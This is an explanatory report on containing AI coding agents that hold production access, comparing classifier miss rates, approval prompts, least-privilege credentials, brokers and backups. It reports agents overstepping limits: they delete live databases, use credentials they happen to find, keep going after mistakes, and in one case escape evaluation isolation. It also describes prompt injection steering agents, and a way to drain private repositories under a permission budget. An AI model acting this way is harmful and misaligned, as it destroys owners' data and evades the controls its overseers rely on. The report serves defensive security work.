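Whether 11% is tolerable depends on how often an agent proposes such a command and what the agent can reach. If each command has an 11% chance of getting through, independently of the others, there is about an even chance that at least one of six will run. That hardly matters if the agent can only edit a test copy, but a single command may be enough to cause harm if the agent has Pellow's superuser login.

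Willison worries more about prompt injection. Anthropic reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, in a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. In a separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks built to find weaknesses, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

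### When the request is vague

The main independent test of auto mode is older, and its results are much less favorable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the April version with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts about routine operations work. The tasks are deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some prompts name the exact target, while others are as vague as saying that an old job "could use attention". For each prompt, fixed rules determine which targets the agent may act on.

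The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected a target it should have left alone. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), and blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions. Only 160 of the actions went to the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones among them. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

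Anthropic's own miss rates are far lower:

| Test | Harmful actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real ones, mostly from its employees' work | 17% |
| AmPermBench, April | 142, after deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

These tests give the classifier different problems. The August test used commands roughly like deleting every backup, which looks dangerous whoever proposed it. In AmPermBench, the right and wrong targets are similar. Cancelling a job, for example, looks routine and is harmful only if the job belongs to a colleague, so someone checking the command has to know exactly what the user meant. Ji and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and say its results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from a different kind of work.

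The 17% miss rate in March represents only about nine of 52 actions, all of which Anthropic's employees had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. In ordinary work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions, compared with a fifth of the safe actions in AmPermBench.

AmPermBench is also limited because it used imitations of the real tools, ran each prompt once and relied on a Claude model to judge the actions, though a human reviewer agreed with 44 of 50 judgements. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the newer version. No one had people review the same 253 actions either. An engineer who knows which jobs are hers might do much better than the classifier, if she was still reading the approval requests.

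For Pellow, the two results together suggest that auto mode would probably stop an agent from wiping the bookings database for no reason, but would not reliably identify which of two bookings snapshots the engineer wanted to delete.

Auto mode is nevertheless replacing approval prompts. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward.

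### Checking effects and written rules

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, criticizes commercial agents for often making users choose between constant permission prompts and an automatic reviewer they barely control. Researchers have been testing alternatives.

One approach is to judge what a command does instead of how it reads. Wu and colleagues' program, Caper, runs each command in a container it can restore to its earlier state, gives a model a short report of the effects, and keeps or undoes the changes. On 682 tasks that invite harm, the harmful outcome occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. This suits work on files, but Caper cuts off the network during the run because it can't undo anything outside the container. It therefore couldn't try out a deletion on Pellow's live database.

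Another approach is to write down the policy. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, describes a gate that compares each action with a list of rules, each with a default response. By default, the gate blocks permanent deletion, reading credentials and destructive database statements, and it asks the user before a deployment, a write to a production database or any other change to production. A small, fast model estimates the probability that the action matches each rule, and ordinary code then applies the response.

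Beno tested 28 rules on 2,643 invented actions. With one-sentence rules, the model he eventually chose detected 89.3% of the rule violations and would have interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. After he added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, detection rose to 98.2% and needless interruptions fell to 4.8% (12 of 252 harmless actions). On a smaller set of new scenarios, the model with the improved rules detected 95.6% of violations and would have interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions.

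It therefore helps to state precisely what a rule covers. But the 98.2% isn't comparable with auto mode's 89%. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is building this gate as a product, and language models wrote and labelled all the actions. The gate's task is also easier. It can detect a write to a production database but usually can't determine whether the user wanted it, so it asks her, and the result again depends on whether she reads the prompt.

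Yan's study shows how this can go wrong. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the rules sent back to them. This group blocked less than the people who approved everything one at a time. (Some of its members joined after random assignment had ended.)

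In a third group, a model screened the actions first and sent the participants ten, including all seven that they should have refused. These participants saw far fewer prompts, yet they blocked only 53.9% of those seven actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues from a simulation that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the important ones, but Yan's result suggests that even this may not be enough. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but about 36% of this group also approved permanently deleting an old timesheet.

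### Approving a command or a plan

Some agents can present a whole plan for the user to approve before they start work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, so they evidently read plans more critically. The gap doesn't show how much more danger they catch, because people also reject plans when they would prefer a different design. Nobody has repeated the 1,053-person test with a dangerous step planted in a plan.

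Still, a reviewer can probably catch some mistakes more easily in a plan than in a prompt for a single command. If Pellow's engineer sees only one delete statement, she can't tell why the agent proposed it. If she sees a plan to copy bookings older than two years to an archive and then delete them from the live table, she can notice that the accountant still needs them. Jarmak similarly argues that a prompt before every low-level call hides the decision the reviewer is supposed to make.

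Hossain and colleagues studied harm that only shows up across several steps. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both allowed, so the last prompt looks fine.

In one experiment, four groups of 20 people were given different amounts of information before deciding whether to approve an agent's requests. The group with a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% for the group shown the exact details of the action, and 32.5% for the group shown the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth group saw a screen that used the same facts but summed up their combined effect, and it approved 24.2%, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance. The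 better-informed groups took about twice as long per decision and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. People are unlikely to spend 33 seconds on each of a hundred prompts a day, but that delay is reasonable for one decision about a production database.

A plan can omit harmful actions because the agent writes it before it knows what it will find. No sensible plan for the PocketOS agent's job in staging would have mentioned deleting a volume. Approving a plan is therefore safest when the harness requires separate approval before the agent does anything destructive that the plan didn't include.

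### What a person should still check

Anthropic tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At Pellow, that would include deleting live data or backups, changing who has access to the cloud account, and releasing software to customers. Nobody needs to approve the agent's searches or tests.

When a request leaves the target unclear, the person who made it should also decide, since she knows what she meant and the classifier has to guess. The agent should list the possible targets and ask her. Using a credential that nobody gave the agent for the task should nearly always be refused, so a rule can do that without asking anyone.

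For the decisions that remain, the approval prompt should show the exact database, whether it is production, what the user asked for, and how many records the action affects. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could undo the action. An engineer who reads "deletes 41,000 bookings from production, cannot be undone" has a fair chance of stopping the deletion, even late in the day. She will sometimes approve it anyway, and then only the limits on the agent's credential and the backups the agent can't reach will protect the data.

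## Which limits on access and recovery contain the damage?

Since reviewers approve some dangerous commands and automated checks miss others, the damage often depends on what the agent's credentials permit and what the owner can restore. A company can set most of these limits with features its database, pipeline and cloud provider already offer. The evidence that these limits work for agents comes mainly from incidents and from how the systems are built. Jarmak's literature review found no controlled comparison of the containment measures it recommends.

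### Instructions and enforced limits

If Pellow gives its agent a login that cannot write to the bookings database, the database will reject every write from that login, whatever the agent has read. Telling the agent never to write is less reliable. It will usually comply, but it can misjudge which database it is connected to or follow instructions in a stranger's text.

In a benchmark for agents that work with company data, Jarmak at first relied only on the prompt to stop the agents from altering the code repositories. Jarmak then assigned the files to a different user account, and the operating system blocked the agents' writes.

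The same review cites AgentS4D, a benchmark that planted risks in 328 office-style tasks and ran them with 20 combinations of harness and model. The agents did something unsafe in 68.0% of the 6,560 runs, and in 66.2% they did something unsafe and completed the task. Because the risks were planted, these rates can't predict how often agents act unsafely in ordinary work, but they suggest that an owner can't judge safety by whether the agent completed the task.

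An enforced limit works only if every request passes through it and the agent cannot change it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the enforcing software has to withstand attacks by the agent, as an operating system has to withstand a hostile program. A single weak connection to the outside can let an agent escape a sandbox. The paper cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with some model safeguards reduced, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

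### Giving the agent less access

The first step is to give the agent its own identity. Pellow can then restrict the agent without also restricting the engineer or script that would otherwise share its login, see in the logs what the agent did, and switch it off without locking anyone else out. A separate identity doesn't block anything by itself, and somebody has to create, review and eventually remove each one.

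Jarmak recommends making that identity read-only by default and granting each write separately, for one named action on one target and for a limited time. A read-only login would have stopped the test clean-up that emptied Bruno Lemos's live database, but it does not prevent data from being disclosed. The restriction has to apply to the login or the specific operation. Blocking a whole command-line program also prevents harmless reads, while allowing the program and telling the agent to avoid one option still leaves the agent able to use it.

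A copy of the database solves some of these problems. The agent can run slow queries on it without slowing down the website, and Pellow can remove names and addresses first. But the copy costs money to keep, and masking the data may hide the entry that causes a bug. People sometimes mistake a live copy for a backup. A live copy repeats every change made to the original, so if somebody deletes the bookings from production, they disappear from the copy seconds later.

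Pellow can also keep production in a separate cloud account. A credential for the staging account then can't delete anything in production unless someone deliberately connects the two. This protects against an agent that guesses wrong about which environment it is in, as the PocketOS agent did. Pellow has to set up and pay for some things twice, and a pipeline that deploys to both accounts can still carry a mistake from one to the other.

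Finally, an administrator can set a cap that no role can exceed. Amazon calls one version a permissions boundary. The cap grants nothing, but an action must fall within both the role's permissions and the cap:

allowed actions = role's permissions ∩ cap

If the cap excludes deleting backups, a role with full administrator permissions still can't delete them. This helps when someone accidentally gives a role too many permissions. The cap also has to apply to any new role the agent can create, and the agent must not be able to edit the cap, or it could get around the limit. However, a cap that forbids deleting databases will also block an engineer who has a good reason to delete one, so Pellow needs a separate emergency account.

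### Credentials that expire or stay hidden

An agent can use short-lived tokens instead of a password that works until somebody changes it. The agent's harness proves its identity to the cloud provider, which returns a token that is limited to one role and expires after a few minutes or an hour. If the token ends up in a log, it will probably be useless by the time anyone finds it. A token issued for one task also can't be reused for a later, unintended one. Jer Crane's web-domain token was reused in this way to delete a database.

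Token expiry doesn't help much against a fast mistake. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a 60-second token would have needed a narrow scope to prevent it. Short expiry times also interrupt long jobs unless the harness can renew the token, in which case an attacker who controls the harness can renew it too.

A credential broker goes further by keeping long-lived secrets away from the agent. The broker can carry out operations on the agent's behalf. For example, when the agent requests a restart of the booking service, the broker logs in, restarts the service and returns the result, so the agent never receives a credential. Someone has to write and maintain a broker operation for each action the agent is allowed to request.

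In Hartman's design, which he is promoting as an internet standard, the agent makes the call but receives only a temporary token. One component decides whether to allow the request but holds no credentials, and another issues the token but only with a signed approval from the first. The token is tied to a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Low-risk requests are approved automatically. Moderate-risk requests wait until a person approves them in response to a notification, and destructive requests require a person to approve them on the spot with a second proof of identity.

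The broker protects better against token theft than against an attacker who keeps steering the agent. Hartman says an attacker who hijacks the agent would get only one read-only token that expires within a minute, but this is true only of the token the agent holds at that moment. An attacker who stays in control can have the agent request another, and the broker will approve the request if it looks like routine work.

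It can also plant decoy credentials that no legitimate task needs. If anyone uses one, the broker revokes the agent's real credentials and alerts the security team. This could catch an agent that searches for passwords, but an attacker who makes only routine requests would not use the decoys.

A broker also concentrates risk, because it has to store many long-lived keys or be able to create equivalent ones. Hartman argues against storing such keys in one place, citing the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a program that stores companies' keys for AI services. The attackers collected credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. His separation of the two components reduces this danger, but an attacker who controlled the deciding component could still approve requests from any agent they also controlled.

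### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Suppose Pellow lets customers ask an agent about their bookings. If the agent uses one login that can read every booking, a customer may persuade it to reveal somebody else's. With a delegated token, the request carries the customer's identity and the agent's. If the database applies both sets of limits, the agent can read only what the customer may see and the agent is allowed to read:

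allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

The token has to identify the agent and the customer separately. An agent that uses the customer's login looks like the customer in the logs, and Pellow can't stop it without blocking her as well. OAuth has an extension for exchanging a user's token for one that also names the program acting for the user.

Delegating a user's permissions to the agent works well when the user is the attacker, because the agent can do only what that user is allowed to do. It protects less against third parties. If an engineer asks the agent to summarise customers' emails, the token carries the engineer's identity, so the agent could follow an instruction hidden in an email using the engineer's access.

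Delegation can also be awkward to add. Many older programs log in to the database through one shared account, so Pellow would have to change the program or put a service in front of it. An overnight job runs with no user present, so Pellow has to decide whose permissions it should use and when they expire.

### Making damage reversible

With soft deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour window, a mistaken deletion causes an outage rather than a permanent loss. This protection fails if the same credential can also purge the deleted data or shorten the window.

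Soft deletes usually cover only one kind of deletion. If the cloud provider keeps a deleted disk for two days, Pellow can recover from an agent that deletes the disk, but not from one that empties the bookings table and leaves the disk in place. Soft deletes also don't restore a booking that the agent has overwritten with the wrong date. To undo either of these changes, Pellow needs a database log from which it can rebuild the data as it stood at a chosen moment.

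Backups allow recovery from more of these failures if the agent can't damage the backups. Jarmak says that no credential the agent can obtain should be able to delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten how long it is kept. If the agent needs to know whether last night's backup worked, it can check a read-only monitoring page. Separate administrators should control the backups from a separate account.

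Some storage services can also block all deletions until a fixed date, even by an administrator. This protects the data if an administrator's password is stolen, but Pellow would have to pay for the storage until that date and couldn't remove a customer's data early, even if the customer asked. Restoring a backup discards every booking made since the backup, unless Pellow can recover those another way, and it can't take back data that somebody has copied.

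### One migration under two arrangements

Pellow stores each hire period as text, such as "3–7 July", and wants to store the start and end as dates instead. This requires a migration, which changes the structure of the bookings table and converts the existing entries.

In the weak arrangement, an engineer starts the agent on her own computer. The project's settings contain the superuser login for the production database, and her cloud role can delete the database server and its snapshots. She tells the agent to test the change in staging first. The migration fails on a few odd entries such as "long weekend", and the database tool suggests a reset. The agent mistakes production for staging and accepts, which deletes every booking. If it then deletes the server to start again, the snapshots may be lost too.

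In the strong arrangement, the agent has its own identity and a read-only login to a masked copy. It finds the odd entries there, then writes the migration and tests it on a disposable database in the staging account. It then opens a pull request with the number of bookings that will change and a list of those it can't convert. The engineer reviews the request and corrects the odd entries.

After she approves it, the pipeline sends a backup to the separate account and runs the migration with a login that expires after 15 minutes. The agent never receives that login. The migration adds the new date columns but keeps the old text for 30 days, until a later migration removes it.

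| What goes wrong | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent resets the database it is using | Pellow loses its live bookings | The agent loses a test copy |
| A note in a booking steers the agent | An outsider can use the superuser's login | An outsider can read masked data or propose a bad change |
| The approved migration converts dates wrongly | Pellow needs a backup that has survived | Pellow converts the old text again |

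The pipeline's login needs broader permissions than Pellow might like, because in PostgreSQL only a table's owner or a superuser can change its structure, and an owner can also drop the table. Pellow therefore has to make sure the pipeline runs only the exact file the engineer approved. If she missed a harmful statement in that file, it would still run, and she would need the backup.

The strong arrangement takes longer, especially the first time. That is a lot of procedure for a prototype with no customers, but reasonable for a company that would otherwise lose its bookings.

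Pellow should also test the limits, since a role that looks narrow may inherit other permissions. Jarmak suggests having the agent try a forbidden write with its ordinary identity, which the database should refuse. The agent should also use the temporary identity to check that the intended write works and that related destructive actions fail. Pellow should run these tests on a test copy and repeat them after any change to the roles or tools.

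### When nobody knows what the agent will need

To apply least privilege, somebody has to know what the task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers can list the permissions in advance because each app has a fixed purpose. An agent gets a loosely worded task and learns what it involves along the way.

An agent investigating a slow booking page may need database statistics, server logs or the history of recent releases. Without the logs, it might blame the database for a fault in the last release. But full access to all three systems would let it do much more damage. Jarmak cites one organisation's account of a year of running agents, in which narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information and broad ones let small mistakes do large damage. The account is self-reported, but both problems are plausible.

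Jarmak proposes setting read and write permissions independently, so that an agent can see the whole deployment, including its settings and logs, without being able to change it. This works well for diagnosis, but read access becomes a concern when the useful information includes customers' records or passwords.

Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the tools a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

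They also give an example of how badly a fixed permission can fit an agent's tasks. An agent connected to GitHub with an older type of token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues, but the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

### Permissions that stretch and spring back

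In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic" least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. The owner sets an outer limit that the agent can't exceed without a policy change. Within that limit, each borrowed permission uses up some of the agent's budget every minute, and the budget refills slowly.

In the paper's suggested scale, the power w of a permission is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The cost per minute is

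ρ = s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum covers all the borrowed permissions. The factor h rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time, and s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is all three properties from the Agents Rule of Two in the same session: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate outside. With one of the three properties, s is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

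The system keeps its record of these properties after the agent gives up a permission. An agent that has read private code still has that code in its context, so the system blocks the agent from publishing anything later in the session if it has also read untrusted text.

The independent service that issues the credentials enforces these limits. It also shows the agent the cost of each option before the agent chooses, which the researchers say earlier systems didn't do. They hope this will lead agents to pick less powerful tools and return permissions they no longer need.

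In the paper's worked example, the budget is 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. An agent fixing a failing build first borrows permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it also borrows permission to write, which raises the total to 14 units a minute. It returns both permissions after another six minutes, having used 93 units. Borrowing both from the start for 20 minutes would have used 240 units.

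In the second case, a malicious issue tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository a minute and gets eight before the ninth becomes too expensive. The owner then sees a single request for 22 private repositories from an agent that was supposed to summarise issues. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses all eight, having held each for 11 to 18 minutes. It tries to publish once while holding the repositories and once after losing them, and the system refuses both times.

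The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the model and ran a short simulation with no real agent, so these are not experimental results. The first question on their research agenda is whether agents would respond to the costs at all.

The budget guarantees a limit on how much borrowed power an agent can use over time. An agent that starts with a full budget can spend at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour, plus anything the owner adds. But Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this limits exposure rather than harm, because an agent can disclose data in seconds.

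That gap is larger than the paper's example suggests. If the hijacked agent copied each repository in ten seconds and returned the permission immediately, the paper's formulas imply that it could read all 48 private repositories in eight minutes for less than 170 units. The budget would never block a request. The rule against publishing would still apply, so in this case the forbidden combination protects the code and the budget adds little. The paper leaves attacks on the budget to future work.

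The guarantees also assume that the agent has no other route to a credential, that every tool has the correct label, and that the system can revoke access quickly. Ambient credentials would violate the first assumption. The rule can block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception.

Parts of the idea would be practical today. GitHub can already issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. A company could set short expiry times and a fixed list of forbidden combinations without building the budget.

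### A weakness without a patch

Security teams are used to software flaws that have a CVE number and an update that fixes them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) argues that an agent with too much access is a different kind of weakness. The danger comes from the combination of settings, credentials and connections, and there may be nothing to update because every program is working as documented.

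The example comes from an unnamed company, where three developers had turned off their agents' approval prompts because the prompts slowed the work down. The developers' computers also held credentials for the production database. While debugging, two of the agents dropped tables in production. The tables were temporary ones the developers had just created, and nobody lost any data.

The company didn't treat this as an incident because the actions were authorised and harmless. But nothing had checked whether the tables were temporary or essential, so the same set-up could have deleted the bookings. An alert for dropped tables would also miss an agent that deletes all the rows instead, as some of Kaya and colleagues' agents did when the database blocked them from dropping a table.

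Salomon and colleagues therefore want the security team to open a record for the set-up itself, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability. A set-up qualifies if it persists after the session ends, applies to work the company expects the agent to do, and lets the agent cause a consequential effect. That effect must also go beyond the task, lack a required check, or leave too little evidence to investigate.

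The record has a named owner and stays open until somebody narrows the access, adds the missing check or formally accepts the risk. The company in the example would make production access read-only by default, grant temporary write permission when a task needs it, and require separate authorisation before any change to the database's structure. The team would close the record only after testing every affected computer.

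The argument is mostly persuasive, and it fits the PocketOS case, where the broad token existed before the agent found it. The habit of investigating near misses matters more than the new name, since a security team could track the same problem as an ordinary misconfiguration. The paper's authors concede that the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. They rely on only one case, whose records are confidential, and they work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents. They propose measuring whether keeping such records leads to faster and more lasting fixes, but nobody has done so yet.

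### What official guidance asks for

Official bodies largely agree on least privilege, but mostly recommend rather than require it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the broadest statement from national cyber agencies. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May as joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The announcement lists privilege escalation, unexpected behaviour and unclear accountability among the risks of agentic AI. The guidance recommends ways for governments, critical infrastructure and industry to assess and reduce these risks.

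The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project on agents' identities and permissions. The project would cover identifying and authorising agents, delegating access to them and keeping reliable records of what they did, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* (2026). NIST asked for comments by 2 April to help it decide the project's scope and whether a demonstration would be useful.

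Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. A conference programme for 10 November 2026 lists his session on the next steps. If the project goes ahead, it would probably produce example designs that companies could copy rather than binding rules.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a category called Excessive Agency. Salomon and colleagues summarise its causes as too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The remedies include least privilege, confirmation before high-impact actions and a check on every request. OWASP's separate guide to agents adds limits on how often an agent may call a tool. OWASP cannot enforce these measures, but a customer can require them in a contract.

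Singapore's media and technology regulator asks developers to apply least privilege to each agent's tools, and the country's cybersecurity agency gives similar advice in a draft. China's industry ministry recommends least privilege for the open-source agent OpenClaw and tells companies not to run it with administrator privileges. The Singaporean and Chinese documents are also guidance, but a company that ignores its regulator's advice may have trouble defending itself after a breach.

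The closest binding rule on agents is in the EU's AI Act, and it covers record-keeping rather than permissions. It requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, once the Act's duties for such systems apply. The Act defines high risk largely by a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, so an agent that maintains a camping website would probably not count as high-risk. If Pellow has customers in the EU, data-protection law still requires it to keep their records reasonably secure, whether a person or an agent handles them.

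### How many organisations apply these limits?

There is little direct evidence on which limits contain the damage, and the available figures cover permissions rather than recovery. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. The study predates most agents in pipelines, but it shows the excess permissions that agents were likely to inherit. They also cite a 2023 report from Microsoft, which sells tools for managing permissions, that found cloud identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Some of the unused permissions are there for emergencies, but most could probably be removed.

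The most reliable figure for agents is still Ogenrwot and colleagues' finding that 19% of workflows declared their token's permissions, because the researchers read the files themselves. The figure of 36% for dedicated agent identities is less reliable because it comes from respondents' own reports in Baron's vendor-funded survey.

Neither source covers short-lived tokens, credential brokers or permission caps. There seems to be no survey of how many organisations keep backups that their agents can't delete, or how many have tried to restore one.

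## Is an agent riskier than a person with the same access?

With the same login, an agent is probably riskier than an experienced engineer. Outsiders can steer it through text it reads, and it often lacks the information an engineer would use to recognize what the company can't do without. But an agent has no grudge to act on, and its owner can restrict and test it much more easily than they could an employee, so it should rarely need the same login.

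### Two outages caused by people

People with legitimate access destroyed production systems long before agents existed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the company lost its primary database on 31 January 2017. A secondary database copied the primary and stood ready to take over. Heavy load that evening, partly from spam, broke the copying. To restart it, the engineers had to empty the secondary and copy everything across again.

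The copying program hung without explanation. The engineers tried it several times, changed the database's settings and restarted the database, but the program still hung. It was waiting for the primary database to start sending data, which is normal. Neither GitLab's instructions nor the official documentation made this clear, and the colleague who knew wasn't around.

At about 23:30 one engineer guessed that the earlier attempts had left files behind and decided to empty the secondary's folder again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The two servers' names differed by one digit. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

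GitLab then found that its nightly backups didn't exist. The backup program had been failing because of a version mismatch, and the mail server had rejected the emails that reported the failures. The company recovered with a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost roughly six hours of changes, including an estimated 5,000 projects and 700 new user accounts.

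Four weeks later, an Amazon employee took down much of S3, the company's file-storage service, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) says the employee was authorised and following an established procedure to remove a few servers. One input to the command was wrong, so it removed too many, including servers that kept track of every stored file in the region. Amazon had to restart two large subsystems completely, and S3 took more than four hours to return to normal. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't update its public status page properly because the update tool also depended on S3.

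Amazon changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block removals that would take any subsystem below its minimum capacity. GitLab mostly worked on recovery, with hourly snapshots and monitoring of its backups, and tried to make it clearer which server an engineer was using. It chose not to focus on blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that blocking one command wouldn't protect against a failed disk or the many other ways to lose data.

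The GitLab engineer and the agents at PocketOS and elsewhere made very similar mistakes, each treating a live database as disposable.

### How often people cause breaches

Two famous outages don't show how often people make such mistakes. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), covers more than 22,000 breaches. People inside the breached organisation played a part in 12% of them, by accident or on purpose.

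The report attributes nearly 9% of breaches to errors and just under 4% to insiders who misused their access. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives 8% and 3%, which better fit the report's case counts of 1,750 and 766 out of about 22,600. By either set of figures, insiders' errors caused more than twice as many breaches as their misuse did. Developers and system administrators are among those who most often make these errors, and they tend to have access to more data than other staff.

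These figures are little help in assessing the risk of deletions, because Verizon counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorised person is confirmed to have received data. Neither the GitLab deletion nor the S3 outage would qualify. The percentages are also shares of known breaches, so they don't show how often an employee with a production login causes one. The collections of agent incidents have the same limitation for agents.

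The fairest test would be to give engineers and agents the same login and tasks, including a few traps such as two servers with nearly identical names, and compare the damage. The experiments on overstepping tested only agents, and in Anthropic's test, people approved commands rather than carrying out the work. A comparison therefore has to combine different kinds of evidence.

### Three views of the same token

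After the PocketOS deletion, some engineers argued that an agent, a script and a person with the same token pose the same risk. They reasoned that any of the three can make a mistake, so the company should fix the system so that one mistake can't do serious damage. Amazon made much the same argument about Kiro. The S3 repair supports this view, because a minimum-capacity check would stop an agent's wrong input as well as a person's.

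The engineers are right about the worst case, since anyone holding a token that can delete a disk can use it to do so. But the risk also depends on how likely each holder is to delete the disk. An agent may choose a deletion that nobody planned, whereas a tested script runs the commands somebody wrote for it.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, argues that agents differ from people because a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that agents have no real sense of blast radius and tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. He offers no data, and Railway had an obvious reason to draw attention to the agent's part in the deletion. Yet Railway's main fix was to make API deletions reversible, which also protects customers from careless people and faulty scripts.

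Some security specialists want companies to treat agents as a separate category. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of Check Point calls an agent in production "a new kind of identity" rather than a tool or a service account. He wants each agent to have its own account, minimal permissions, a real-time audit trail and a baseline of normal behaviour for spotting anything unusual. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which like Check Point sells security products, describes the PocketOS deletion as an access control failure and a predictable result of how companies deploy agents.

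Most of Rose's list would suit any automated account, but the baseline of normal behaviour is harder to apply to an agent. Hartman says that a person's access needs stay fairly stable from day to day, while an agent may read a database for one task and write to a pipeline for the next. An alarm for unusual behaviour would therefore either go off constantly or miss a lot, although Hartman's own broker design includes such a baseline.

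In practice, the three views differ mainly on whether an agent should be allowed to share an engineer's token once the system has good safeguards. The specialists would still oppose this, and the evidence on hostile text and on tracing mistakes mostly supports them.

### Knowledge, persistence and found passwords

A Pellow engineer knows that the company can't survive long without its bookings table and that the accountant runs a report from it every Friday. Perhaps nobody has written either fact down. An agent has only its training, its instructions and what it reads during the session, so it may lack both facts, which makes Abdelwahab's point about blast radius plausible.

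But someone who knows what matters can still run a command on the wrong server. The GitLab engineer surely understood the value of the primary database. The team had also been dealing with one problem after another since about 19:00, and tiredness may have contributed. An agent could check the server's name before every destructive command, with the same care at any hour, but agents often don't check, as Ji and colleagues' tests with vague requests showed.

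After the mistake, the GitLab engineer stopped the command and the team asked colleagues for help, as Abdelwahab says people do. Agents in Chen and colleagues' tests often carried on long after they had seen they couldn't fix the problem. Before the deletion, though, the GitLab engineers had behaved rather like those agents. They kept retrying a program they didn't understand, and then one of them acted on a guess.

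Agents sometimes report their own mistakes. The agent that deleted William Baude's syllabus left him a note about it. An agent that stops and reports a mistake is about as helpful as a person who does the same, as long as somebody reads the report in time.

An engineer who finds an administrator's password in a configuration file probably knows that using it could get her fired. The PocketOS agent and some of Kaya and colleagues' small models used credentials they had found. An agent can also search thousands of files in the time an engineer takes to open a few, so it is more likely to come across a forgotten password.

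### Motives and deterrence

When employees misuse their access, they mostly do it to make their work easier. Verizon gives convenience as a motive in 60% of misuse breaches, money in 33%, and a grudge in 4%. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home.

An agent has no debts and won't take the customer list to a competitor, which removes part of the insider risk. This is probably the clearest way in which agents are safer than people. But an agent can still break rules for convenience. One that uses an administrator's password to finish a job is acting for much the same reason as an employee who uses a personal email account for work.

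An agent without human motives can still behave badly. The OpenAI agents that escaped their isolation in 2026 did so without an outsider directing them. When an attacker does direct an agent, its actions serve the attacker's malicious aims.

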